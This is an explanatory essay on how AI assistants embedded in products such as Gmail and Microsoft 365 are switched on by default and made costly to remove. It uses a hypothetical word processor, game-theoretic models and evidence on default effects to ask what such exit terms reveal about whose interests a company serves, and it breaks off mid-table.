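# Paid opt-outs and sticky defaults as signals of whose interests an assistant serves

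## Embedded assistants, defaults and the cost of leaving

An embedded assistant is an AI assistant that a company builds into a product people use for another purpose, such as email, documents or messaging. Examples include Copilot in Microsoft's office programs, Gemini in Gmail and Meta AI in WhatsApp. Unlike a stand-alone chatbot, which people seek out, an embedded assistant appears in a program they opened to do something else, and it is often already on. People who don't want it must find out whether they can get rid of it, and doing so may take time, cost money or mean losing features they liked. The companies tell users that the assistant works for them. How the assistant is introduced, and on what terms people can refuse it, may be evidence of whose interests it serves.

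For *Imposing AI* (2025), the design researchers Beignon, Thibault and Maudet gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of such features over four months from September 2024. The examples came from 53 programs that had previously worked without generative AI. Strava, an app for logging runs and bicycle rides, had added AI comments to people's workouts without offering a way to turn them off. Notion, a note-taking program, put an AI summary field into each new database, and users could not remove it with the menu command that deletes every other field. The researchers drew heavily on programs they use themselves, so the collection shows that large companies do such things but not how often. They call some of the designs harmful, but they do not claim to know the companies' motives or argue that anyone intended harm.

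### Defaults and active choice

Suppose a company sells a word processor called Foolscap for $8 a month. It then adds a panel beside the page, with an assistant that can draft, summarise and rewrite text, without asking subscribers whether they want it. The panel stays there if a subscriber does nothing.

"Assistant on" is then the default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. Foolscap's maker is the default setter, the party that chooses it. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, apply the term to firms, organisations and government agencies, and treat a default as something from which people may infer what the setter knows or wants. Subscribers can still switch the assistant off, so the default does not bind them. A sticky default is one that most people keep, whether because they like it, never noticed it,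 or find leaving a nuisance.

Foolscap's maker could have done almost entirely without a default. When it opened that Monday, the program could have asked "Do you want the assistant?" above two buttons of equal size, and kept the document closed until the subscriber pressed one. This is an active choice. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied one at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to state on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. About 5% never returned the form, and the company treated them as having declined, a rule it did not publicise. So even this active choice had a default. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Active Choice, Implicit Defaults, and the Incentive to Choose*, argue that this implicit default is part of what moves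 people to choose. In Foolscap, the implicit default would be a document that stays closed, which would give subscribers a strong reason to press one of the buttons.

An active choice requires a "No" button, not just "Yes" and "Maybe later." Beignon and colleagues found that programs often offered people who wanted to decline an AI feature only the option to postpone it.

An active choice isn't always the right design. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a default serves people well when it is the option that would be best for a large majority of them. Forcing a decision works better when people's needs differ widely and they tend to put things off, but worse when they lack the knowledge to decide. Foolscap's subscribers might include a dyslexic student who would use the assistant hourly, a lawyer whose clients' letters must not pass through it, and a great many people with no strong view.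 Which design suits them depends on the proportions of each group, which an outsider rarely knows.

### Four ways in which refusal can cost something

An exit cost is whatever a person must give up to remove or refuse the assistant. The simplest kind is a fee, known as a paid opt-out. For example, Foolscap might cost $8 with the assistant and $10 without it. The term also covers paying to avoid the data use behind a feature. Foolscap's maker might read subscribers' documents to improve the assistant, but exempt those who pay $2 more. Offering a service to people who either accept data use or pay a fee is called "consent or pay". If Foolscap stays at $8 without the assistant and adding it costs $3, the $3 is an ordinary charge for an extra, because refusing the assistant costs nothing.

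Subscribers may also keep paying for an assistant because they don't know they can get a plan without it. Suppose the company moves every subscriber to an $11 monthly plan that includes the assistant, and shows the old $8 plan only to people who have begun to cancel. Subscribers who don't find the old plan pay an extra $36 a year for an assistant they may never use. The dispute over Microsoft's 365 plans concerns an arrangement of this sort.

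Turning off an assistant can also disable other functions. In Foolscap, one switch might control both the assistant and the spelling checker, so users couldn't turn off the assistant alone. Google's mail and office programs come close to this. Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* reports that a person who turns off every "smart features" setting to remove Gemini, Google's assistant, also loses spelling and grammar corrections and the sorting of incoming mail by priority. A user can partly remove Gemini by leaving the Gmail group of features on and turning off only the group for Google's office programs, but flights and invitations that arrive by email then stop appearing in the calendar. On a workplace account, only the administrator can remove Gemini completely.

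Engadget interprets the design as a deliberate attempt to discourage opting out. Google describes the settings on its help page as permissions to use a person's content, and one permission could plausibly cover both an assistant and a mail sorter, since each has to read the mail. That would explain why they share a switch, but not why Google couldn't offer finer controls. Google says on the same page that some smart features have individual controls and keep working when the main Gmail setting is off.

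Opting out also takes time and effort. Behavioural scientists use "sludge" to mean friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. *Sludge and transaction costs* (Shahab and Lades, 2021) sorts it by the costs people experience: searching, evaluating, implementing, and the psychological cost of frustration or stress. A Foolscap subscriber has to find the setting, work out what it will disable, change it on a laptop and again on a phone, and perhaps click past a message asking whether she is sure she wants to fall behind her colleagues. Economists who study such costs often value the time at an hourly rate, but the annoyance is harder to price. At $30 an hour, twelve minutes comes to $6, or three months of the $2 fee above.

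Converting time into money hides a difference in what the company receives. If a subscriber pays $2 to be without the assistant, the company gets the $2, but it gets nothing from the twelve minutes she might spend in the settings instead. It gains only from the people who give up and keep the assistant, and only if their keeping it brings the company revenue, data or market position. The time needed also varies between users, since a confident user may need one minute for what takes someone else an afternoon or a phone call to a relative.

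### What "aligned with the user" can mean

In the narrowest sense, an assistant is aligned with its user if it does what the user tells it. In a broader sense, it must do what the user would want on reflection. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, gives a well-known version of this standard, which is that anyone who designs the setting in which people choose should help them choose better "as judged by themselves". In a still broader sense, the assistant must serve the user's welfare, which can differ from both what they ask for and what they would want on reflection. A Foolscap subscriber who asks for a more confident covering letter may get one, but may later wish the assistant had flagged the exaggeration in it. The help may also leave the subscriber writing worse letters in five years.

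These readings all compare the assistant with the user but leave out the company. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) treat alignment as a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and consider an assistant misaligned if it favours one of them at another's expense. One of their cases is a developer who gains at the user's expense, for instance by manipulating the user. Aguirre and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *AI loyalty* that many systems only appear to act in their users' best interests and in fact promote those of their makers, through technical design that may be deliberate or accidental.

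Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of assistants that people use over long periods are fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has undertaken to act in the interest of someone who relies on them. On this view, developers owe their users loyalty. They may make a profit, but they may not let their interest in engagement, retention or revenue override the user's interest when they decide how the system works. A developer can breach this duty without harming anyone, just as a trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture she profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because her judgment was compromised from the start.

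Lange acknowledges the sustained objections to earlier proposals that would make digital platforms in general into fiduciaries, including that the conflict of interest is built into the business and that the label could crowd out stronger regulation. The fiduciary argument also leaves largely open whether loyalty extends to people who refuse an embedded assistant. Lange's duty is based on the user's reliance on the assistant, but the lawyer who wants Foolscap's assistant gone relies on the word processor, not the assistant.

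### The model, the product and the terms

At least three things about an assistant can serve the user or fail to. The first is the model's answers, including whether its edits improve the letter and whether it recommends the company's paid templates when free ones would do. The second is the product's design, which includes where the button sits, how easily people open the assistant by accident, and how often the program advertises it. Beignon and colleagues observed that pressing the space bar launched the assistant in Notion, while other commands needed a slash. The third is the terms of distribution, which cover who gets the assistant without asking, at what price, and what they must give up to be without it.

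Different people may control each of them. Foolscap's maker might rent its model from an AI laboratory that has no say in the subscription plans. Lange assigns each duty to whoever holds the relevant control. Lange also insists that aligning a system's behaviour is a different task from aligning the developer's choices, and the Foolscap case supports this. Subscribers could be charged $2 to go without an assistant that gives frank, excellent advice, or be able to remove for free, with one click, an assistant that steers everyone who keeps it towards the template shop. However good the assistant's answers are, only the design and the terms can satisfy a subscriber who wants no assistant.

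Google's terms vary by region while the product stays much the same. According to its help page, smart features are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. For users in all of these places except Japan, Google cites consent as its legal basis for personalising these features from their mail and documents. The regional differences are more likely to reflect legal requirements than greater concern for users in those places.

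### What the companies claim, and what their terms could show

The largest platforms all say their assistants are on the user's side. Suleyman's memo *An AI companion for everyone*, written when he headed Microsoft's consumer AI division, promised that Copilot would be "always strongly aligned with your interests". Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) describes Gemini Spark as an agent that "takes action on your behalf and is under your direction". *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Mark Zuckerberg published in August 2026, says the personal agent Meta is building "will work 24/7 on your behalf".

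These claims differ in kind. Acting on someone's behalf and under their direction mostly means following instructions, and a company could keep that promise while charging people to go without the agent. Alignment with a person's interests is a broader promise, and it is harder to limit to the assistant's answers. In *Your AI Companion*, Suleyman (2025) went further and told users that they set the boundaries, which bears directly on whether they can switch the assistant off. In a later post, he denied that Microsoft was chasing engagement or screen time. That is a claim about the company's own aims, the kind that distribution terms can most directly support or undermine.

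Suppose a platform switches an assistant on for everyone and requires a certain amount of money or effort to leave. The strength of this as evidence that the platform gives its users' welfare little weight against its own gain depends on how much more likely such a platform is to set these terms than one that gives users' welfare a great deal of weight. If both kinds of platform would have chosen the same terms, the terms are not evidence of which kind this one is.

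An assistant may be hard or expensive to opt out of for innocent reasons. The company may believe, perhaps rightly, that most subscribers will want it. Two functions may share a permission or a piece of code. Shahab and Lades note that friction can build up unintentionally, because the experts who build a system no longer notice what confuses newcomers, and that some friction protects privacy or security. Outsiders can check what each explanation predicts. For example, a company that had simply not noticed that a switch was hard to find would be expected to move it once people complained, and would have no reason to hide the cheaper plan as well. Outsiders can also compare features within one company. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a feature that connects Gemini to a person's mail and photos, which Google leaves off until the user turns it on. The company can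 therefore ask first when it chooses to, at least for a feature that uses data this personal.

If nine in ten Foolscap subscribers still have the assistant after a year, they may like it or may never have opened the settings, and the figure alone cannot show which. The fact that an assistant is expensive or difficult to leave is not evidence that the model gives bad advice, and a free and obvious off switch does not show how the assistant treats the people who keep it.

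## What a default and an exit cost reveal in economic theory

A company that switches an assistant on for everyone usually knows more than its users about how well the assistant works, and for whom. Users may therefore take the default as informed advice. Whether they are right depends on what the company wants, and game theory can show fairly exactly how.

### A default as a message

Altmann and colleagues model one default setter and a large population of users. Each user picks an action, z, from a short ordered list. For Foolscap's subscribers, z could be how much of their writing they leave to the assistant, from nothing to whole letters. The best z depends on an uncertain state of the world, θ. In the high state, the assistant is good at the work subscribers do, and they should use it heavily. In the low state, it is bad at that work, and they should use it little or not at all. The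 two states are initially equally likely.

A user's payoff is U_A(z, θ). The setter's payoff from that user's choice is

U_P = μ·U_A + b(z).

The platform gain, b(z), rises with z because Foolscap's maker earns more the more people use the assistant. The alignment weight, μ, is how much the setter counts the user's welfare relative to its own gain. A setter with μ = 0 cares only about b, while one with μ = 1 gives the user's payoff and its own gain equal weight, so the two can still conflict. The setter's interests coincide completely with the user's only as μ grows without limit.

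The setter receives a private signal about the state that is right with probability q, which lies between 1/2 and 1. Users receive private signals of their own, whose accuracy varies across the same range, so some users know more than the setter and others less. The setter then chooses the default. Users see it, weigh it against their own signals, and decide whether to opt out. There is no exit cost, and everyone is rational.

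A setter with good news sets the default to "on", because heavy use is probably best for users and certainly best for b. A setter with bad news faces a trade-off. Setting "off" would steer people towards what suits them but reduce the setter's gain, while setting "on" might persuade some of them to use the assistant more than they should. Altmann and colleagues show that everything the default can convey depends on c, the probability that a setter with bad news chooses "off".

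Suppose the setter's signal is right 80% of the time, and a subscriber knows only that the assistant is on. If c is 1, she should put the chance that it suits her work at 80%. If c is one half, the setter may have chosen "on" to hide bad news, so the chance drops to 60%. If c is 0, the setter chooses "on" whatever it has learned, so the chance stays at her prior of 50%.

Game theorists call this last case babbling. A fully selfish setter would choose the same default whatever it knew about the assistant, so the default carries no information. Altmann and colleagues prove that defaults convey nothing when μ is below one threshold, and that full honesty is possible when μ is above a second, higher threshold. In between, c never falls as μ rises, so defaults are more informative the more the setter cares about users. The pattern held in their laboratory test.

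In the model, an "off" default that conveys any information comes only from a setter with bad news, and a selfish setter never gains by choosing it. A company that leaves a profitable feature off is therefore easier to believe than one that turns it on, unless the law required it to leave the feature off.

Users who know the least rely most on the default. The lawyer who must keep clients' letters away from Foolscap's assistant will opt out whatever the setting is, while a newcomer with no view may reasonably follow it. But newcomers who know that the setter is selfish will ignore the default too, so a purely selfish default should influence no one. If users stay with it anyway, either they have misjudged the setter or something outside the model is keeping them there, such as inattention or an exit cost.

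The framework builds on Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a sender who knows more than a receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender stays truthful but becomes vague, reporting only the range in which the truth lies. An estate agent who wants buyers to bid a little too high might describe houses as "sound" or "in need of work" and never give a repair estimate. Altmann and colleagues replace the sender's words with a default. Economists call a message cheap talk when a false one is as easy to send as a true one. A default fits this definition because setting it to "on" takes no more effort when the assistant is bad.

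*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that full honesty is possible when the parties have common interests, but that parties with directly opposed interests do no better than under babbling, where messages carry no information. The notes credit Thomas Schelling with this contrast in 1960 and describe Sobel and Crawford's work as an attempt to cover the cases in between, which presumably include most companies and their customers.

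Even a well-meaning setter depends on being believed. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) note in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* that the original model typically has several equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which each side does its best given what the other is doing. Babbling is always one of them. If subscribers have learned to ignore defaults, Foolscap's maker gains nothing by setting honest ones. Altmann and colleagues deal with this by studying the most informative equilibrium, which both sides prefer, although a cynical public might never reach it.

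### Working back from the terms to the motive

The model derives the default from μ, which everyone in the model knows. Outsiders can see the default and the exit terms but have to infer μ from them. The representative survey in Altmann, Falk and Grunewald's *Communicating through Defaults* (2025) found that consumers commonly think companies set defaults strategically, which suggests that many people already reason this way.

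Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a default reveals about a company. Imagine 2,000 companies that have each added an assistant to a product. Half are user-serving, with a high μ, and half are platform-serving, with a low one. Suppose a user-serving company switches its assistant on for everyone with probability 0.6 and a platform-serving company does so with probability 0.95. These probabilities are invented, and the results depend on them. Then 600 user-serving and 950 platform-serving companies have their assistants on. Someone who learns only that an assistant is on should lower the probability that its maker is user-serving from 50% to 600 in 1,550, or about 39%.

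That is a modest change because both kinds of company often do the same thing. The exit terms distinguish them better. Suppose that, among companies with the assistant on, 95% of the user-serving ones and 50% of the platform-serving ones offer a free and visible way to remove it, while the rest obstruct removal.

| What an outsider observes | User-serving companies | Platform-serving companies | Chance that the company is user-serving |
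|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Assistant on | 600 | 950 | 39% |
| Assistant on, exit free and visible | 570 | 475 | 55% |
| Assistant on, exit obstructed | 30 | 475 | 6% |

A free exit raises the estimate from 39% to 55%, since half of the platform-serving companies offer one too. An obstructed exit changes it much more, lowering it to 6%, because on these figures a user-serving company almost never has one. The 6% therefore depends heavily on the assumption that well-meaning companies seldom obstruct exits by accident. If a quarter of them did, the estimate would be 24%.

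The conclusion also depends on the initial belief. Someone who thought only one company in five was user-serving would raise that estimate to 23% for a company with a free exit and lower it to below 2% for one with an obstructed exit.

An outsider can learn in this way how much weight a company's actions give to its customers' interests, but that weight need not come from goodwill. Altmann and colleagues suggest that a firm expecting to deal with the same customers for years may count their satisfaction more heavily than one that deals with each customer only once. If Foolscap's maker treats subscribers well because they could easily switch to a rival, its μ may fall when the rival closes.

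### Hassle and fees

In the model of defaults, leaving a default is free. Adding an exit cost shows which companies would want one, and how charging a fee to leave differs from making leaving a nuisance. The following example is original, and its figures are invented.

Foolscap's assistant is on by default. Its value to subscribers is spread evenly from −$10 to $10 a month, so the average is zero and half of them would rather not have it. The platform gain, b, is $3 a month from each subscriber who keeps the assistant. Foolscap's maker values a dollar of its subscribers' welfare at μ dollars of its own.

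If leaving takes trouble that a subscriber values at k dollars a month, she leaves only if the assistant is worth less than −k to her. The share who keep it is (10 + k)/20, and the average subscriber's welfare is (10 − k)²/40. Foolscap's maker therefore gets

μ(10 − k)²/40 + 3(10 + k)/20.

Plotted against k, this curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end. Its value is 2.5μ + 1.5 with no hassle and 3 with a hassle of $10, which is enough to stop everyone. The $10 hassle therefore gives a higher value only if μ is below 0.6, or b/5 for other values of b up to $10. A smaller hassle beats no hassle only if regard for subscribers is even lower, with μ below about 0.35 for a hassle of $3.

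A fee differs because the platform keeps it. If the exit cost is a fee of f dollars, Foolscap's maker also collects f from the (10 − f)/20 of subscribers who pay to leave. The fee that maximises its payoff is

f = (b + 10 − 10μ)/(2 − μ).

With b at $3, a company that doesn't care about its subscribers charges $6.50, while one with μ = 1 charges $3, exactly the revenue it loses when someone leaves. At that price, subscribers leave only if the assistant bothers them more than their staying benefits the company, and the combined benefit to both sides is as large as it can be.

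| Exit terms | Subscribers who leave | Average welfare per subscriber | Company revenue per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exit | 50% | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Hassle worth $3 | 35% | $1.23 | $1.95 |
| Fee of $3 | 35% | $1.23 | $3.00 |
| Fee of $6.50 | 17.5% | $0.31 | $3.61 |
| Hassle worth $10 | 0% | $0.00 | $3.00 |

An opt-out fee no higher than the revenue the company loses is compatible with full regard for users, if that means counting their dollars equally with the company's. A $2 fee is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lost revenue, which companies rarely publish. A fee well above any plausible estimate of that loss is stronger evidence that the company puts its own interests first.

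Equal regard is a lower standard than loyalty, however. The $3 fee still leaves subscribers about $1.27 a month worse off on average than a free exit would, and 15% of them keep an assistant they dislike because paying to remove it would be worse. A trustee could not justify taking that much from a beneficiary by showing that the trustee gained slightly more. In the formula, the fee falls to zero once μ reaches 1.3, so a company that put its users clearly ahead of itself would charge nothing.

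In the table, the $3 fee earns Foolscap's maker as much as an obstacle that stops everyone, and it leaves subscribers much better off. A company free to choose should therefore never prefer the obstacle, whatever its μ. If it does, the reason must be something the table leaves out. A fee appears on the price list, where customers, journalists and regulators can object to it, whereas most people find a buried switch only when they go looking. A fee also keeps only those who mind the assistant least, while a time-consuming exit tends to keep some people who mind it a great deal but don't have the time.

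### Innocent reasons for a sticky default

In terms of the 2,000 companies, an innocent explanation is one that makes user-serving companies more likely to choose the terms in question.

The simplest explanation is that most people are better off with the assistant on. Carroll and colleagues model employees who can change their retirement savings rate, and analyse when a benevolent planner should rely on a default. Changing the rate takes more effort on some days than others, so it makes sense to wait for a day when it takes less. Until then, the employee bears a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the default and her best savings rate. Some employees also give the present too much weight and keep putting off the change.

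Procrastinators whose best rate is moderately far from the default can end up worse off than those for whom the default is terrible, because a terrible default gets the second group to act at once. Foolscap's mildly irritated subscribers are in much the same position, because the assistant never annoys them enough to make them act that day. The planner's best policy may be a default in the middle of what people need, a default deliberately set away from the middle, or a forced choice. A well-meaning company could therefore be right to have a sticky default.

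Even when subscribers are evenly divided, a company that cares about them may choose "on" as the default. Suppose that changing the setting takes Foolscap's subscribers $2 worth of effort in either direction. The average subscriber is then as well off with the assistant initially on as with it initially off, at $1.60 a month. But 60% end up with it on if it starts on, compared with 40% if it starts off, and the company earns $3 from each subscriber who has it on. Any company with something to gain would therefore choose "on", however much it cared about subscribers. If that is the normal situation, the 0.6 in the earlier example is too low. If it were 0.95, an outsider who learned that the assistant was on would keep the estimate at 50%.

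None of this justifies making it harder to opt out. Carroll and colleagues' planner has no revenue at stake and chooses the default, taking the effort of opting out as given. The case for a good default depends partly on the minority being able to leave it.

The size of the minority's loss is uncertain. The economists Goldin and Reck argue that people may keep a default because changing it is costly to them or because they are making a mistake, and that the right policy depends on the mixture. Using data on American retirement plans, they find that employers should promote active choices if the real cost of opting out is less than about $120 to $180, or 6 to 9% of the apparent cost. Otherwise, employers should choose the default that the fewest people will leave. Those figures imply that employees behave as if opting out cost them around $2,000. Few people would put the trouble of filling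 in a form that high, but some of the cost could be worry or the effort of working out what to do. A company that sets its assistant to "on" because few people will opt out is following a respectable rule, but the rule is much easier to defend when the company does not profit from users' inertia.

Maintaining a version of Foolscap without the assistant might also cost money, because engineers have to test each update twice and support staff have to know which version a caller is using. If each subscriber who opts out adds $1 a month to the company's costs, the fee that a company with μ = 1 would charge rises from $3 to $4. A fixed cost can justify offering no exit at all, but only if it exceeds what the exit is worth. In the example, an exit with a $3 fee adds about $1.2 million a month to the combined welfare of the company and its subscribers, compared with no exit, if there are a million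 subscribers, but only about $2,450 if there are 2,000. A small developer can therefore plausibly cite the expense of a second version, but a very large one needs better evidence, especially if it already maintains such a version for schools, office administrators or another country. If Foolscap's maker still runs its old $8 plan for those who ask, the cost of running that plan cannot explain why the company hides it.

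Bundling can also lower the price for people who want the assistant. Suppose it costs $1 million a month to build and run, and most of that cost is fixed. If only 200,000 subscribers bought it separately, each would have to pay about $5 a month. Spreading the cost over all one million subscribers adds $1 to each bill. The 200,000 save $4 each, and the other 800,000 pay $1 for something they didn't order. A company that cared about its users could reasonably make that trade.

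Bundling can explain why subscribers get no discount for turning the assistant off, but not why they would be charged extra to do so or why the switch would be missing or hard to find. Readers who have paid for a newspaper's sports pages can throw them away, and subscribers who have paid for the assistant could turn it off without affecting anyone else's bill. If each use of the assistant costs the company money, subscribers who turn it off also reduce its expenses.

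### Easy exit as a costly signal

A default is cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send. A free exit can cost the company revenue, so offering one may be a costly signal, meaning an action that is easier for an honest party to take than for a dishonest one, which makes it credible.

Warranties are the classic case. The maker of a good washing machine can promise free repairs at little expense because few machines will break, while the maker of a bad one would lose a lot of money on the same promise. Free exit works similarly for an assistant. If the assistant's value to Foolscap's subscribers ranged from −2 to 18 dollars, instead of from −10 to 10, only a tenth of them would want to remove it. Letting them do so for free would cost the company 30 cents per subscriber a month, instead of $1.50.

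*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that a seller who may stay silent but may not lie can end up revealing his product's true quality. If a seller of boxed apples promises "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, he reveals the number. Where quality is hard to check but breakdowns are easy to see, a full warranty can have the same effect, and buyers offered less than a full one infer that the seller is trying to mislead them. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

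Subscribers who find no free exit need not assume the worst about the assistant, because Grossman's argument depends on conditions that may not hold here. It requires the full warranty to be the best deal the two sides could make, so that only a seller with something to hide would offer less. But as the $3 fee shows, a company that counts users equally may still charge for an exit when each departure costs it revenue. The argument also requires customers to notice what the seller left out. The signal can also fail when there are few sellers. In that case, Gal-Or (1989) finds in *Warranties as a Signal of Quality* that warranties reveal quality perfectly only when the products are neither too similar nor too different.

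Money-back guarantees are a closer parallel to an assistant, because people often leave because the product suits them poorly, not because it is faulty. In *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms and the Role of Consumer Protection*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2013) study a seller who first sets a price and a refund, then forms an impression of whether the product suits a particular customer, and then gives advice. The customer buys the product, tries it, and then keeps it or cancels.

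Suppose a seller charges $100 for a service and spends $30 setting it up, then another $50 providing it if the customer stays. A customer who stays earns the seller $20. If the refund on cancellation is only $20, a customer who cancels earns the seller $50, so the seller will recommend the service to anybody. If the refund is $90, the seller loses $20 on each cancellation and will recommend the service only to customers who are more likely than not to keep it. Customers who understand this can trust the advice.

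Inderst and Ottaviani also consider customers who believe whatever the seller tells them. These customers expect to be happy with the product, so they place little value on a generous refund, and the seller does best with harsh terms that penalize them if they turn out to be wrong. A legal minimum right to cancel helps them. Forcing the seller to change its refund makes matters worse for customers who are skeptical of the sales talk, because the seller had already chosen a refund generous enough to make its claims believable.

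Microsoft's promise about Copilot's alignment with its users is sales talk in this sense. A free exit would give users some reason to believe such a promise. A company that expects users to believe it anyway has little reason to offer a free exit, and Inderst and Ottaviani's model predicts restrictive terms in that case.

These theories mostly assume that people use their rights. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding 1982), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, drops that assumption. In its first model, half of the customers never claim on a warranty. Since buyers cannot see quality directly, a firm maintains it only to avoid paying claims, so its incentive depends on the size of the payment multiplied by the share of customers who would claim it. If nobody would claim, quality falls to nothing. People who never claim therefore depend on those who do, and are better off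 buying the same products as them. Foolscap's passive subscribers similarly depend on the few who go through the settings and leave.

Golding then lets firms decide how much time a claim takes. Firms can make claiming easier at no cost, down to some minimum, but the market does not settle with every firm at that minimum because a newcomer can always offer a larger payment with more hassle. That offer attracts people who place a low value on their time, and some who would never claim and so don't mind the hassle. All the firms in this model seek profit, so a tedious claims process is not a sign that a firm is unusually bad. Golding expects a firm that relies on its reputation and repeat custom to behave better, because an easy claim is a good way to keep a disappointed customer.

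Inertia weakens the signal more directly. If exit were effortless and all of Foolscap's subscribers acted on their preferences, half would leave, and the company would lose $1.50 per subscriber a month compared with offering no exit. If only one in ten of that half ever leaves, the company loses 15 cents, which a little goodwill or one avoided complaint might cover. A company with no regard for its users can therefore afford to advertise a one-click off switch. Suppose that, for this reason, 90% of the platform-serving companies in the earlier example offer a free and visible exit, instead of half. Seeing one would then raise the chance that a company is user-serving from 39% to just 40%.

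To be convincing, a company has to give up something that inertia would otherwise protect. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) examines how a sender can communicate more by visibly destroying money as well as talking. Giving up revenue from passive users is less wasteful, because the users benefit. Foolscap's maker could ask everyone directly, or switch the assistant off for people who hadn't used it in three months. If it asked, and answering took no effort, half of its subscribers would say no and it would lose the full $1.50. Compared with offering a free switch that one in ten would use, asking costs the company $1.35 per subscriber a month and is worth $2.25 to the average subscriber. Asking is therefore worthwhile for a company whose μ is above 0.6. Below that same threshold, a prohibitive hassle is worthwhile instead.

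## Experiments on why people keep a default

Suppose 80% of Foolscap's subscribers still have the assistant switched on after a year. Experiments can help explain a figure like this, because researchers assign each person a starting default and can see what people choose once that default is removed.

### How much a default changes what people choose

The standard experiment offers two groups the same thing. One group gets it unless they opt out, and the other gets it only if they opt in. The difference in take-up is the default effect. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of this kind, involving 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its take-up by 0.68 standard deviations (written d = 0.68). A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ. Where people made a yes-or-no choice,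 the difference in take-up averaged 27 percentage points.

If 40% of Foolscap's subscribers would turn on an assistant that was off by default, an effect of that size would mean that 67% would keep one that was on by default. About two in five of that 67% would have it on because of the default.

The results behind the average varied widely. In 46 of the 58 comparisons the default had a clear positive effect, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than elsewhere, and worse in environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as what they already had. People could easily see an assistant that appears in a familiar program as both.

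The best-known example of a default effect is weaker evidence than the experiments. European countries that presume consent to organ donation have donor registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher than countries that require people to sign up, but this comparison isn't randomized, and the countries differ in other ways.

Published experiments may also exaggerate the effect, since studies that find no effect often go unpublished. In 2022 this possibility set off a dispute about nudges, which include defaults and other techniques that steer choices while leaving people free to choose otherwise. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, had pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect size of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was 0.62. They found signs of publication bias and calculated that severe bias would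 reduce the overall average to 0.03, but found only partial support for bias that severe.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several ways of correcting for missing studies. The overall effect fell to 0.04, and it almost disappeared for nudges that inform people or help them carry out their intentions. For a third group, which includes defaults and other changes to the range of options or their consequences, the corrected estimate was 0.12, and the data were about equally likely with or without an effect. When the analysis used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one.

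Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found overall averages near zero, but they exempted defaults from their doubts. They cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this exception, so it adds no independent evidence. A more useful clue comes from trim and fill, a correction both teams applied, which estimates the results missing from a lopsided set and adds them back. It left Szaszi and colleagues with an average of 0.08 across all nudges, but raised the average for defaults alone from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their bias tests because the studies vary so much, but they found no sign that many failed default experiments are missing.

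Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, suggest this may be because researchers don't bother to run experiments on defaults when everyone already expects them to work. They object mainly to averaging the effects of different nudges. The largest effect in the nudge data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when the portions were 50% larger. Averaging this with the effect of rearranging a vegetarian menu produces a number that describes neither effect.

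Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the critics' own models imply widely varying effects, and that the nudges with positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This reply is weaker than it looks, because any widely spread set of effects centred on zero has a positive half, but it does show that an average near zero leaves room for many nudges that work. A paper listed in New Economics Papers (2025) pools earlier meta-analyses of nudges and related techniques and finds a corrected mean of 0.063, again with large unexplained differences.

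The dispute suggests that 0.68 overstates the average effect, but none of the critics shows that defaults have no effect. It also means that nobody can subtract a figure in this literature from Foolscap's 80%, because the effect on a particular product depends on why its users stay.

### Whether people consider the setter's motive

One reason people keep a default is that they trust whoever set it. Altmann and colleagues recount that psychologists and marketing researchers disagreed about this before economists modelled it. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) used questionnaires about imagined situations, and their results support the idea that people keep a default because they read it as the setter's recommendation. Brown and Krishna (2004) argued that shoppers who ask why a profit-seeking firm chose a default may instead become suspicious and make up their own minds.

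In the model of defaults as messages, people should follow a default set by someone who shares their interests and ignore one set by someone purely selfish. Altmann and colleagues tested this at the University of Bonn with 288 participants, mostly students. Half of the participants set defaults and the other half made decisions.

In each of 50 rounds, the decider had to say whether a hidden set of nine cards contained more red or more black cards. A correct answer earned 50 points, worth half a euro. The setter received a hint that was right 80% of the time and then chose "more red" or "more black" as the default. The decider saw the default and either two or five of the cards, then pressed a button to accept the default or opt out. Opting out took one more click.

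The researchers varied only what the setter earned. In one version, the setter was paid when the decider was right. In another, the setter was paid whenever the decider answered "red", whatever the cards showed, much as Foolscap's maker gains whenever someone keeps the assistant. In a third, half of the setters had each incentive, and deciders did not know which kind of setter they faced. The 2013 working paper reports the results.

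| Setter's interests | Defaults that matched the setter's hint | Defaults that deciders accepted |
|---|---|---|
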